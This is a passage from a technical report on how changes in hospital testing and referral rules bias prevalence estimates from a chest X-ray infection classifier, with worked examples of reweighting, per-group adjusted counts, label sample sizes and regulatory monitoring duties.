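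The team needs answers only for the steps that change, but it needs the whole list of steps to know who reaches the changed ones. A hospital that stops requiring symptoms will see little difference in who arrives if family doctors still refer only people who have symptoms.

### Which way the rates move

To predict whether a prevalence estimate will be too high or too low, the team considers who enters or leaves because of the change. After an expansion, the new sensitivity is an average of the old sensitivity and the sensitivity among the newcomers, weighted by the number of infected people in each group. Suppose the classifier used to flag 160 of 200 infected people, or 80%, and the new rule brings in 50 more, of whom the classifier flags 30, or 60%. Sensitivity becomes 190 / 250, or 76%. The team could have predicted this fall knowing only that sensitivity among the newcomers was below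 80%.

Likewise, the false-positive rate is an average over uninfected people, and prevalence is an average over everybody. When a rule removes people, each average moves away from its value among the people removed.

Let s₀ and f₀ be the old sensitivity and false-positive rate, s₁ and f₁ the new ones, and θ the true intake prevalence. The new flag rate is s₁ θ + f₁ (1 − θ). Putting this into the adjusted count with the old rates and subtracting the true θ gives

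error = [(s₁ − s₀) θ + (f₁ − f₀) (1 − θ)] / (s₀ − f₀)

The denominator is positive for any useful classifier, so the adjusted count is too high if sensitivity and the false-positive rate both rise, and too low if both fall. If they move in opposite directions, the direction of the error depends on prevalence. For example, if sensitivity rises by 5 points and the false-positive rate falls by 2, the adjusted count is too low when fewer than two in seven people in the intake are infected, and too high when more are. At a prevalence of 2%, a one-point change in the false-positive rate has the same effect as a 49-point change in sensitivity.

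### Five changes compared

The next table applies the procedure to a classifier that predicts a respiratory infection from a chest X-ray and the patient's age. The classifier does not receive symptoms, earlier test results or the scores of an upstream model. Two of the changes have two rows because the prediction depends on a detail of the workflow. A question mark means the team cannot deduce the direction from the workflow alone.

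| Change | Predicted shift | Intake prevalence | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Adjusted count with old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capacity, same criteria, places by lottery | None | Same | Same | Same | Correct |
| More capacity, same criteria, sickest first | Both assumptions fail | ? | Down | Down | Too low |
| Symptom requirement dropped | Both assumptions fail | Down | Down | Down | Too low |
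| Age limit lowered from 60 to 40 | Covariate shift | ? | ? | Down | ? |
| Earlier blood test required, its errors unrelated to the X-ray | Label shift | Up | Same | Same | Correct |
| Earlier blood test required, its errors shared with the X-ray | Both assumptions fail | Up | Up | Up | Too high |
| Upstream cut-off raised | Both assumptions fail | Up | Up | Up | Too high |

When a clinic tests the sickest people first, expanding its testing capacity adds people who are less sick. Their X-rays are clearer whether or not they are infected, so the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate both fall. Prevalence could rise or fall, because the sickest patients may have heart failure rather than the infection.

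Dropping the symptom requirement usually lowers prevalence among those tested, because people without symptoms are usually less often infected. But prevalence might rise if a hospital first offered the new tests to symptomless relatives of known cases. Sensitivity may hardly change, as with the antigen test in children in Baltimore.

The effect of changing the age limit is the hardest in the table to predict. Younger people have fewer scars and other lung diseases, so the false-positive rate should fall. Prevalence depends on which age groups the infection is spreading in, and sensitivity depends on how the model uses age. Although the step selects patients using only an input, the old data contain nobody under 60, so the team cannot estimate p(y | x) for younger patients from them. It could check whether sensitivity differs between patients in their sixties and eighties, but applying that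 trend to a 45-year-old would be a guess.

Requiring a positive blood test before the X-ray raises prevalence among the patients who reach the model, as long as the blood test is better than chance. The predicted rise in sensitivity is less certain. If the blood test turns positive in the first days of an infection, before the lungs show damage, it could bring in infected people whom the X-ray model misses, so the team should ask a clinician when in the illness each test works best. The prediction is safer when the upstream test is a model that reads the same X-rays, because both models respond to similar signs.

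In the rows where the team can deduce every direction and the adjusted count is wrong, the adjusted count exaggerates a real change in intake prevalence, rising or falling further than the prevalence did. A manager who sees only the dashboard could easily conclude that the disease had changed, since intake prevalence did move in that direction.

Widening access can also raise the false-positive rate. Dockès and colleagues describe a 2017 competition to predict from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. To be in the data, people had to be smokers with no recent illness such as pneumonia, among other criteria. A hospital that used the winning model on everyone with a CT scan would also be using it on people with pneumonia, which the model might mistake for cancer, so the false-positive rate could rise. To predict the effect of widening access, the team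 therefore needs to know who the new people are and what other illnesses they have.

### Reading a causal diagram

A long list of steps is easier to check as a diagram. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, recommend causal diagrams, which show variables as points joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to take a different value would change how likely each value of B is, with everything else held constant. To decide which way an arrow runs between an image and a label, they imagine editing the image digitally. The edit would change a radiologist's outline of a tumour but not a laboratory result, so the image causes the outline but does not cause the result.

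A selection node in the diagram represents whether a case entered the data, and the arrows into it come from whatever influenced entry. One of the paper's examples is a set of skin photographs with biopsy results. In its diagram, skin cancer changes how a lesion looks, the lesion's appearance affects how suspicious a doctor is, suspicion leads to a biopsy, and only biopsied lesions enter the dataset.

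In that diagram, cancer can affect selection only through the image. Two lesions that look identical have the same chance of a biopsy whether or not they are cancerous, so selection leaves p(y | x) unchanged. This covariate-shift assumption fails if the doctor also asks whether the lesion has been growing. Cancer makes growth more likely, and growth makes the doctor more suspicious, but a single photograph does not show growth. The diagram then has a second path from cancer to the selection node that bypasses the image.

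Castro and colleagues distinguish the same four types of selection as Zadrozny. They give hospital admission as an example of selection on the true class alone, which produces label shift (they call it prevalence shift). The example is right only if admission depends on whether a patient has the disease and not on how severe it is. Hospitals mostly admit people who are seriously ill, and serious illness also shows on a scan, so admission usually depends on both the class and the inputs.

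To represent a rule change, the team can add a node for the rule version, with an arrow into the selection node. For example, the hospital used to test only people with a fever and now tests everyone it admits. Infection makes people ill to varying degrees, severity affects both the X-ray and the chance of a fever, and fever and the rule version together determine who gets a test.

The rule version is unrelated to fever among all patients but related to it among tested patients, because everyone tested under the old rule had a fever. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, here whether a patient is tested, a collider. Looking only at cases with one value of a collider can create a link between its causes. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin cell damage, which both sunlight and genes can cause. Among people with damaged cells, those who avoided the sun are more likely to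 have a genetic predisposition.

In the hospital, the rule version is linked to fever, fever to severity, and severity to the X-ray. The X-rays of infected patients therefore differ between rule versions, and label shift fails. If fever and the X-ray were related only through infection, this link would disappear among infected patients, and label shift would hold.

A diagram that left out severity would wrongly predict label shift. Every missing arrow is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another, and such claims are easy to make by accident. In *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021) recommend assuming that variables are independent only where knowledge of the field supports it. A hospital that follows this advice will more often predict that both assumptions fail, and will sometimes collect labels it did not need.

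### What to record

The first of the recommendations by Castro and colleagues is to gather enough background information to reconstruct how the data came about. For selection, a hospital needs four things attached to every case:

- the reason for testing, which staff should enter on the day, with more than one answer allowed;
- the referral source, including people who came on their own initiative;
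- the version of the testing or referral rule, with the date on which that site began to apply it;
- the version of any upstream model, with the score it gave and the cut-off in force.

The date must be the local one because a published date may be wrong for some patients. In the Netherlands, nursing-home staff gained access to COVID-19 tests four days before access became easier for residents. The hospital should also record each week how many people were turned away at each step and how ill they were. Without these records, it cannot tell whether tests were allocated by lottery or given to the sickest first.

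Suppose a hospital's classifier flagged 30% of patients in May and 22% in June. The hospital's records show that two thirds of the June patients came with symptoms, and that the classifier flagged 30% of them, as before. The other third came for a new check before surgery, and the classifier flagged 6% of those. The new group accounts for the whole fall, and there is no sign of a change among the usual patients. The hospital cannot work out from these records how many people in the new group are infected, because nobody has measured the classifier's error rates in that group.

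### Can a team rely on what it knows about the workflow?

The method assumes that the team knows the selection steps and can judge how each selection variable relates to the inputs, and that the direction of the error follows from this.

Guidelines, appointment systems and software settings contain much of what a team needs to know about the steps, but staff do not always follow written rules. In the Swedish mammography trial, for example, radiologists recalled fewer than half of the women whom the software marked as extra high risk. A nurse may also let through a patient who looks ill but does not qualify, and a doctor may report a made-up fever to get someone a test. A hospital can count the people in the intake who do not meet the criteria and the eligible people who never arrive, though these counts will miss patients who qualified only because of a made-up symptom. If either number is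 large, the team should base its predictions on what staff actually do.

Judging how a variable relates to the inputs is easier than it sounds, because the team needs only the direction. Most clinicians would agree, for example, that sicker patients have worse X-rays. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people decide whether to come for reasons nobody records. A team that opened a walk-in test site in Rotterdam could have predicted that visitors would be less likely to have symptoms than people with appointments. Predicting that they would also be much older would have been much harder, so a classifier that uses age would have received quite different inputs without the team expecting it.

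Checking against another hospital's data may not reveal such a misjudgement. Dockès and colleagues point out that separately collected datasets can share a recruitment bias, for example if severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere.

Once the team knows whether sensitivity and the false-positive rate will rise or fall, it can work out the direction of the error, unless the two move in opposite directions. Prediction is harder when several things change at once. If a hospital drops its symptom requirement in the same month that an upstream team raises its cut-off, one change lowers the false-positive rate and the other raises it, and the team cannot tell from the directions alone which effect is larger. When American hospitals cancelled planned operations in spring 2020, COVID-19 patients were also arriving. Both changes would raise the share of patients with a sepsis alert, so a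 team could have predicted a rise, but not how much each change would contribute. A team with advance notice can ask for the changes to take effect a few weeks apart.

The evidence from real tests is mixed. Among adults in Baltimore, the antigen test had a lower sensitivity and a lower false-positive rate in people without symptoms, as the table predicts. Radiologists had a higher sensitivity and a higher false-positive rate on the Norwegian mammograms with the highest AI scores, which also fits the table. But in the comparison of 13 tests before and after referral, none showed the expected pattern, although many of those tests depended on a doctor's judgement rather than a fixed cut-off. All of these comparisons were made after the fact, so a prediction that a hospital wrote down before changing its rule would be a better test of the method.

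A team that knows the workflow can therefore tell when to stop trusting its monitor, and often whether the monitor's estimate will be too high or too low. It can't correct the estimate from this knowledge alone, because knowing the workflow doesn't show how large the error is.

### Checking the prediction with labels

Singh and colleagues use causal diagrams to choose a model's inputs before it moves to a new site. In one simulation of flu diagnosis, the sites differ in patients' ages and in how they measure temperature. A model that used only age and the risk of exposure kept its accuracy as the sites became more different, while a model that also used temperature got worse. This supports the idea that knowing in advance what will change helps, though the simulated data came from the same diagram that the method relied on.

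They acknowledge that most of their assumptions can't be tested without labelled data from the new site, so background knowledge of plausible shifts is critical. The exception is an assumption about the inputs within recorded groups, such as men and women, which can be tested without outcome labels. A hospital that draws its own diagram faces the same limit. It can check whether the X-rays have changed overall, but it needs to know who is infected to check whether they have changed among infected patients.

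Workflow knowledge is still worth using, because a prediction from it at least gives the team something specific to check. A monitor that uses the adjusted count relies on an assumption that is equally untestable without labels, and often nobody has written that assumption down.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should monitor deployed AI tools with formal hypothesis tests, which have known error rates. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for post-deployment surveillance. In their scheme, the hospital first tests for a change in the data. If it finds one, it tests whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance it chose beforehand. The performance test needs recent labels,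 which they admit are often late, expensive or missing.

Tests for a change in the data can lack power when the inputs are as complex as images, so a hospital that waits for a significant result might miss a shift it caused itself. It could instead use its knowledge of the workflow and run the performance test whenever a selection step changes.

Knowing the workflow also helps in choosing what to measure. Dolin and colleagues give classification accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right, as an example of a performance measure. In the earlier example of a hospital that began to test a fifth of the people without symptoms, accuracy rises from 80% to 93% because most of the newcomers are healthy and easy to classify. A test for a drop in accuracy would miss both the fall in sensitivity and the change in the adjusted count, which reached minus 17%. The hospital should test the two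 error rates separately.

Predicting the direction of a change also reduces the number of labelled cases needed to detect it. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a one-sided test needs about a fifth fewer cases than a two-sided test. The hospital has to choose the direction before it sees the labels, and if it chooses wrongly, the test will not detect the change.

### What regulators ask for

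Regulators have begun to ask about changes in who uses a medical AI system and how, but so far in general terms. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which is not guidance and creates no duties, lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, workflow and clinical guidelines among the things that can affect a device's performance. The FDA asked companies, hospitals and the public what prompts them to evaluate a device more closely, with comments due by 1 December 2025. A new referral rule would be a reasonable answer, but none of the questions is about how patients reach the device. The document also treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing, although a hospital would have to respond to them differently.

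The European Union's AI Act, amended in July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale according to a written plan. The European Commission must publish guidance on that plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Many medical devices that use AI count as high-risk, and the law firm Reed Smith gives 2 August 2028 as their deadline for complying with the high-risk rules.

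The start date of the monitoring duty is less clear. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, gives 2 August 2026 for systems in products such as medical devices. The amendment postponed only parts of the Act's third chapter, and the monitoring duty is in a later chapter. But the postponed parts include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a manufacturer could argue that the duty has no effect on its device before 2028. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 might also release medical devices from the high-risk requirements altogether, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026).

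A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply is generally subject to the amended Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A new testing rule can double a classifier's false-positive rate without any change to the classifier's design, so introducing the rule would presumably not count as a significant design change.

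The monitoring duty also falls on the provider, usually the manufacturer, but it is the hospital that knows when its referral rule changes. A manufacturer that receives only the classifier's inputs and outputs cannot use the method described here. Its monitoring plan would have to include a way for hospitals to report changes in their selection steps, preferably in advance.

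## Estimating and re-validating after a selection change

A hospital that knows its testing rule has changed can sometimes correct its prevalence estimate with data it already has. It needs a record of the factors that determine who is tested, and its old labelled data must include the kinds of people tested under the new rule. If either is missing, someone has to establish the true infection status of the newly included people, which is slow when few of them are infected.

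### Estimating separately within each group

In the example of 100,000 people, a hospital that had tested only people with symptoms also began testing a random fifth of everyone else. Adjusting the count with the old error rates gave an estimate of minus 17% infected, when the true figure for the intake was 5.5%. If the hospital splits the intake by symptoms and adjusts each part with its own error rates, the estimate is correct.

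| Group | Tested | Flagged | Flag rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With symptoms | 6,100 | 1,940 | 31.8% | 80% | 20% | 19.7% |
| Without symptoms | 18,780 | 452 | 2.41% | 50% | 2% | 0.85% |

For people without symptoms, the calculation is (0.0241 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or 0.85%. Both estimates match the true shares, 1,200 of 6,100 and 160 of 18,780. Weighting the estimates by group size gives the correct 5.5% for the whole intake.

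This works because the hospital tests everyone with symptoms, as before, and chooses among the rest at random, so each class within a group keeps the same distribution of inputs. The estimates would stay correct even if infection later rose in one group and fell in the other.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou call this pattern sparse joint shift in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022). The joint distribution of the class and a few features may change, but the remaining features keep the same distribution among cases that match on the class and those few features. Their example is a company whose customers start leaving more often in some American states and less often in others, while the customers who leave the company in any given state look the same as before.

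*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) shows that applying the adjusted count within each group is then enough to determine the class shares. One condition is that the classifier still separates the classes within every group, which a classifier that simply flagged everyone with symptoms would not do.

Chen and colleagues also offer an algorithm that searches for the shifted features when they are unknown. A hospital that knows its own testing rule can skip this search. On real datasets, the algorithm cut the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard methods, though Tasche found inconsistencies in the algorithm that could prevent it from finding the best solution.

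The other condition is harder to meet. Every combination of group and class in the new intake must also occur in the old data, but the hospital never tested anyone without symptoms under the old rule. It doesn't have the 50% and 2% figures in the table.

The hospital can't safely guess the sensitivity or the false-positive rate either, especially the false-positive rate. If the hospital assumed a false-positive rate of 1.5% instead of 2%, the estimate for people without symptoms would more than double, to 1.9%. If it assumed 2.5%, the estimate would fall below zero. Assuming a sensitivity of 40% or 60% instead of 50% matters much less here, moving the estimate only to 1.1% or 0.7%.

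Liverpool faced this problem in November 2020, when the city offered a rapid antigen test made by Innova to residents without symptoms. *Study‐design in pandemics* reports that the test had been little evaluated in such people and that this use fell outside the developers' certification. The University of Liverpool's team insisted that about 6,000 of the volunteers also take a PCR test. The rapid test detected 28 of the 70 people whose PCR test was positive, a sensitivity of 40%. According to *Rapid antigen testing in COVID-19 management for school-aged children*, this was substantially lower than in the government's initial validation.

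### Reweighting the old data

Splitting the intake into groups becomes impractical when a rule depends on several things at once, such as symptoms, age and referral source, because some groups will contain very few labelled cases. The hospital can instead weight each old labelled case in proportion to π₁ / π₀, the case's new selection probability divided by its old one.

Suppose the old rule had already tested everyone with symptoms and a random 10% of the rest, and the new rule raises the 10% to 20%. Patients with symptoms get a weight of 1 and patients without get a weight of 2. The old data contain 1,200 infected people with symptoms, 960 of them flagged, and 80 without, 40 of them flagged. The reweighted sensitivity is

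(960 + 2 × 40) / (1,200 + 2 × 80) = 1,040 / 1,360

or 76%, which is correct for the new intake. The same weights give a false-positive rate of 5.7%, and the adjusted count comes out at the true 5.5%.

A hospital that never counted the people it turned away cannot calculate the selection probabilities, but it can often work out their ratio. In this example, the share of the intake without symptoms rises from 60.6% to 75.5%, a factor of 1.25, and the share with symptoms falls from 39.4% to 24.5%, a factor of 0.62. These factors are the weights, and their ratio is again two to one. Dockès and colleagues describe such weights more generally as the likelihood of a case in the new data divided by its likelihood in the old.

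Both ways of forming the weights assume that infection within each group is as common as it was when the hospital collected the old data. If infection among people without symptoms had doubled since then, the reweighted rates would give a prevalence of 5.9% instead of the true 6.1%. Estimating group by group would avoid this small error.

The error is much larger if the hospital did not record the selection variable. Suppose it recorded age but not symptoms, and the rates of symptoms and infection do not vary with age. Each age group has then grown by the same factor, so every case gets the same weight and reweighting changes nothing. The hospital still uses the old sensitivity of 78% and false-positive rate of 8.2%, and gets an adjusted count of 2.0% instead of 5.5%. It could not tell from the calculation that it had corrected for the wrong variable.

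Reweighting the old X-rays using the classifier's own inputs would not fix this. The weights can make the distribution of inputs in the old X-rays match that in the new ones, but the method assumes that p(y | x) stays the same, and selection on unrecorded symptoms has changed it.

### How many new labels it takes

To measure the classifier's rates among people it has never seen, the hospital has to give some of them the definitive test. The number needed follows from the usual formula for a proportion. Estimating a sensitivity near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

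1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 96 infected people

Only infected people count toward this estimate, but the hospital has to test uninfected people too in order to find them. Among people without symptoms, where prevalence is 0.85%, it would have to label about 11,300 people at random to find 96 infections. That is 60% of everyone without symptoms in the new intake. Among people with symptoms, about 490 labels would be enough. A margin of 5 points would require 384 infected people, more than the 160 in the group without symptoms.

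In Liverpool's testing programme, 70 infections gave a sensitivity estimate of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 52%. *Sense and sensitivity* discusses pilot data from the city, which contained 45 infections among 3,026 people and gave a sensitivity of 49%. Sampling error alone could explain the difference between the two estimates.

In Wales, care-home staff without symptoms took both rapid and PCR tests as a matter of policy between May and August 2021. *Test performance of lateral flow rapid antigen tests for COVID-19* (Hogg, Boots and colleagues, 2023) reports 115,593 matched pairs of same-day results, of which 499 (0.43%) were PCR-positive. At that rate, finding 96 infections would take about 22,000 pairs. No hospital would order that many tests just to check a classifier, but in Wales they were already being done for another reason. A deployer should look for routine testing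 of this kind before paying for new labels.

The 11,300 labels would also give the false-positive rate to within about 0.26 percentage points. The adjusted count divides that error by 0.48, so the prevalence estimate would be uncertain by about 0.5 points, when the prevalence itself is only 0.85%. Chance variation in the flag rate of another intake of the same size would bring the total uncertainty to about 0.7 points. Simply counting infections among the labelled people gives the prevalence to within 0.17 points. For a group with so little infection, then, the adjusted count is a poor way to track prevalence even when every assumption holds, and a regular random sample of labels would be better.

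### Choosing whom to label by score

If the hospital labels people at random, most of the labels go to people whom the classifier confidently and correctly clears. It can get by with fewer labels if it chooses some people more often than others, as long as it knows each person's chance of being chosen and that chance is never zero. It then weights each labelled person by one divided by that chance. If it labels a random one in ten of the unflagged people and finds eight infections, it estimates that the classifier missed 80.

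Here the classifier flags 452 people without symptoms, 80 of them infected, and misses another 80 infections among the 18,328 it does not flag. The next table compares ways of choosing whom to label. In the last row, half of the missed infections are among the 2,000 unflagged people with the highest scores.

| People labelled | Labels | Margin on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 2,450 | ±21 points |
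| Everyone flagged, and a random 2,000 of the rest | 2,450 | ±17 points |
| A random sample | 11,300 | ±10 points |
| Everyone flagged, and a random 43% of the rest | 8,300 | ±10 points |
| Everyone flagged, the 2,000 highest unflagged scores, and a random 27% of the rest | 6,900 | ±10 points |

The savings are modest. Labelling everyone flagged takes 452 tests and finds half of the infections. The hospital must test about 230 unflagged people to find each of the others. The classifier's scores help find them only if the missed infections score higher than healthy people do, and after testing expands, many of the new infections may show no signs on an X-ray. A hospital that labelled only the cases near the threshold would miss those infections and overestimate the classifier's sensitivity.

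Published gains can be much larger. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the cases into groups, allocate labels in proportion to group size, and use the model's scores to choose cases within each group. They simulated this on six datasets. On images of handwritten digits, where the model misclassified about 1% of cases, random sampling's mean squared error with 100 labels was about nine times that of their method. On credit-card defaults, where 19% of predictions were wrong, it was 1.4 times that of their method with 500 labels.

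With 50 labels on a breast-cancer dataset, choosing by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while using scores and groups together did better than random. On another set of digits, however, scores alone did better than scores and groups together.

These results are for the overall error rate, which is easier to estimate than sensitivity. Of the classifier's 452 errors among people without symptoms, 372 are false alarms, and labelling everyone it flagged is enough to find them all. A method can therefore estimate the overall error rate very efficiently with little data on missed infections.

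### When outcomes are missing as well

The methods so far assume that the hospital knows the true class of everyone in its old data, or of a sample it chose itself. Often, though, doctors decided who got the definitive test, so the hospital faces selective labelling as well as a change in intake. *Beyond the Training Distribution*, from June 2026, addresses both problems. In its setting, an old hospital has inputs for all its patients but outcomes for only some, and a new hospital has inputs but no outcomes. The aim is to estimate the average error a fixed model would make at the new hospital before anyone uses it there.

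The estimator starts with a second model, m(x), which learns from the labelled patients how large an error to expect at inputs x. Averaging m(x) over the new hospital's patients gives a first estimate, and a correction based on the labelled patients' actual errors, L, then improves it:

estimated error = (1/n) × [ Σ m(x) over the new patients + Σ w(x) (L − m(x)) over the labelled old patients ]

Here n is the number of new patients, and w(x) is the number of new patients with inputs x for each labelled old patient with the same inputs. If m predicts an average error of 0.30 for some kind of patient and the labelled ones average 0.40, the correction adds 0.10 for every new patient of that kind. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in m and in the weights, so it shrinks quickly when both are reasonably accurate.

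The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Among old patients with the same inputs, those with recorded outcomes are like those without.
- The chance of each outcome at given inputs is the same in both hospitals, which is covariate shift.
- Every kind of patient in the old hospital had some chance of getting a recorded outcome.
- The new hospital has no kind of patient that is absent, or almost absent, from the old one.

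The main experiment used intensive-care records from eICU, an American database of more than 200,000 admissions. A model trained on 1,095 patients from one hospital predicted outcomes at three others, whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. The inputs were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes and chose which ones to give the estimators. They kept outcomes for about 30% of the first hospital's patients and made older, higher-risk patients progressively less likely to be among them.

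Across the three hospitals, the new estimator had the least bias. A method that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the error, and the overestimate grew as outcomes were recorded more selectively. The new estimator's advantage was less consistent in total error, which also includes random variation. The covariate-shift method did about as well at one hospital, and a method that corrected only for selective labels did about as well at another. At the third, the results were too uncertain to show which method was best.

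The simulated outcomes followed the same rule in every hospital, and whether an outcome was recorded depended only on the inputs, so the first two assumptions held by construction. In separate tests, the researchers violated these assumptions. When a hidden variable affected both the outcome and the chance of recording it, every estimator became biased, although the new one performed comparatively well under mild to moderate violations. The paper also applies the method to four real laboratory outcomes, such as low blood oxygen, but the true error there is unknown because doctors never ordered the tests for many of the patients.

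The covariate-shift assumption rules out many changes in testing rules. This method fails when selection depends on an earlier test whose errors are unrelated to the X-ray, although the ordinary adjusted count still works in that case. It also fails when selection depends on an upstream model's score that is missing from the data, or on a nurse's judgement of how ill someone looks.

A deployer can get around some of these problems by adding variables to x. The classifier doesn't have to use all of them, so the hospital can include symptoms or the upstream score just for the evaluation. The assumptions may then hold after a move to a narrower rule or a higher upstream cut-off. The hospital that starts testing people without symptoms still can't use the method, because its old data contain no such people.

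### What to do with the classifier in the meantime

At 100 definitive tests a day, collecting 11,300 labels would take almost four months. The hospital has to decide what to do with the classifier in the meantime, and every option has drawbacks.

The easiest step is to suspend the prevalence estimate. The classifier keeps flagging patients, but managers lose an early warning of outbreaks. The hospital can preserve some of this warning by still publishing the estimate for people with symptoms, for whom the classifier's error rates are still valid. It should also keep storing scores and symptoms for everyone, so that it can calculate estimates for the missing months once it has the new error rates.

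Suspending the estimate doesn't help patients, and doctors still need to know how likely a flagged person without symptoms is to be infected. The hospital could run the classifier only on the old intake, which would avoid 372 false alarms but miss the 80 infections the classifier would have found among the new people. Making this decision takes far fewer labels than estimating sensitivity. Testing the 452 flagged people would show that about 18% are infected, give or take 3.5 points, compared with 49% of flagged people with symptoms. If the hospital already confirms every flag with a PCR test, it will learn this without extra testing.

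The new rule raises the number of flags from 1,940 to 2,392. If staff can follow up only 2,000, the hospital can raise the threshold to reduce the number without any labels, but it won't know how many of the 1,040 infections it used to catch will now be missed. It can work this out for people with symptoms from the scores in its old validation data, but for everyone else it needs labelled infections, which were already in short supply. Even for people with symptoms, it must recalculate sensitivity and the false-positive rate at the new threshold before it uses the adjusted count again.

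Retraining takes the longest and may not help. The hospital needs labelled examples from the new group, both to train the model and, separately, to validate it. Reweighting the old training data takes less work and is an option where the old and new intakes overlap, but it can make a model worse. Dockès and colleagues trained models on 90,000 participants in the UK Biobank health study to predict who smoked, and tested them on people with a different age distribution. Giving more weight to participants whose ages were more common in the test group improved a simple linear model but worsened a more flexible one, which had less to gain from the weights and was still affected by the extra random variation they add.

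A retrained model also gives everybody new scores, so the hospital has to measure error rates again even for the people with symptoms, whose rates it already knew. Retraining therefore makes sense only if the first labels show that the existing model does badly enough on the new people to justify this work.
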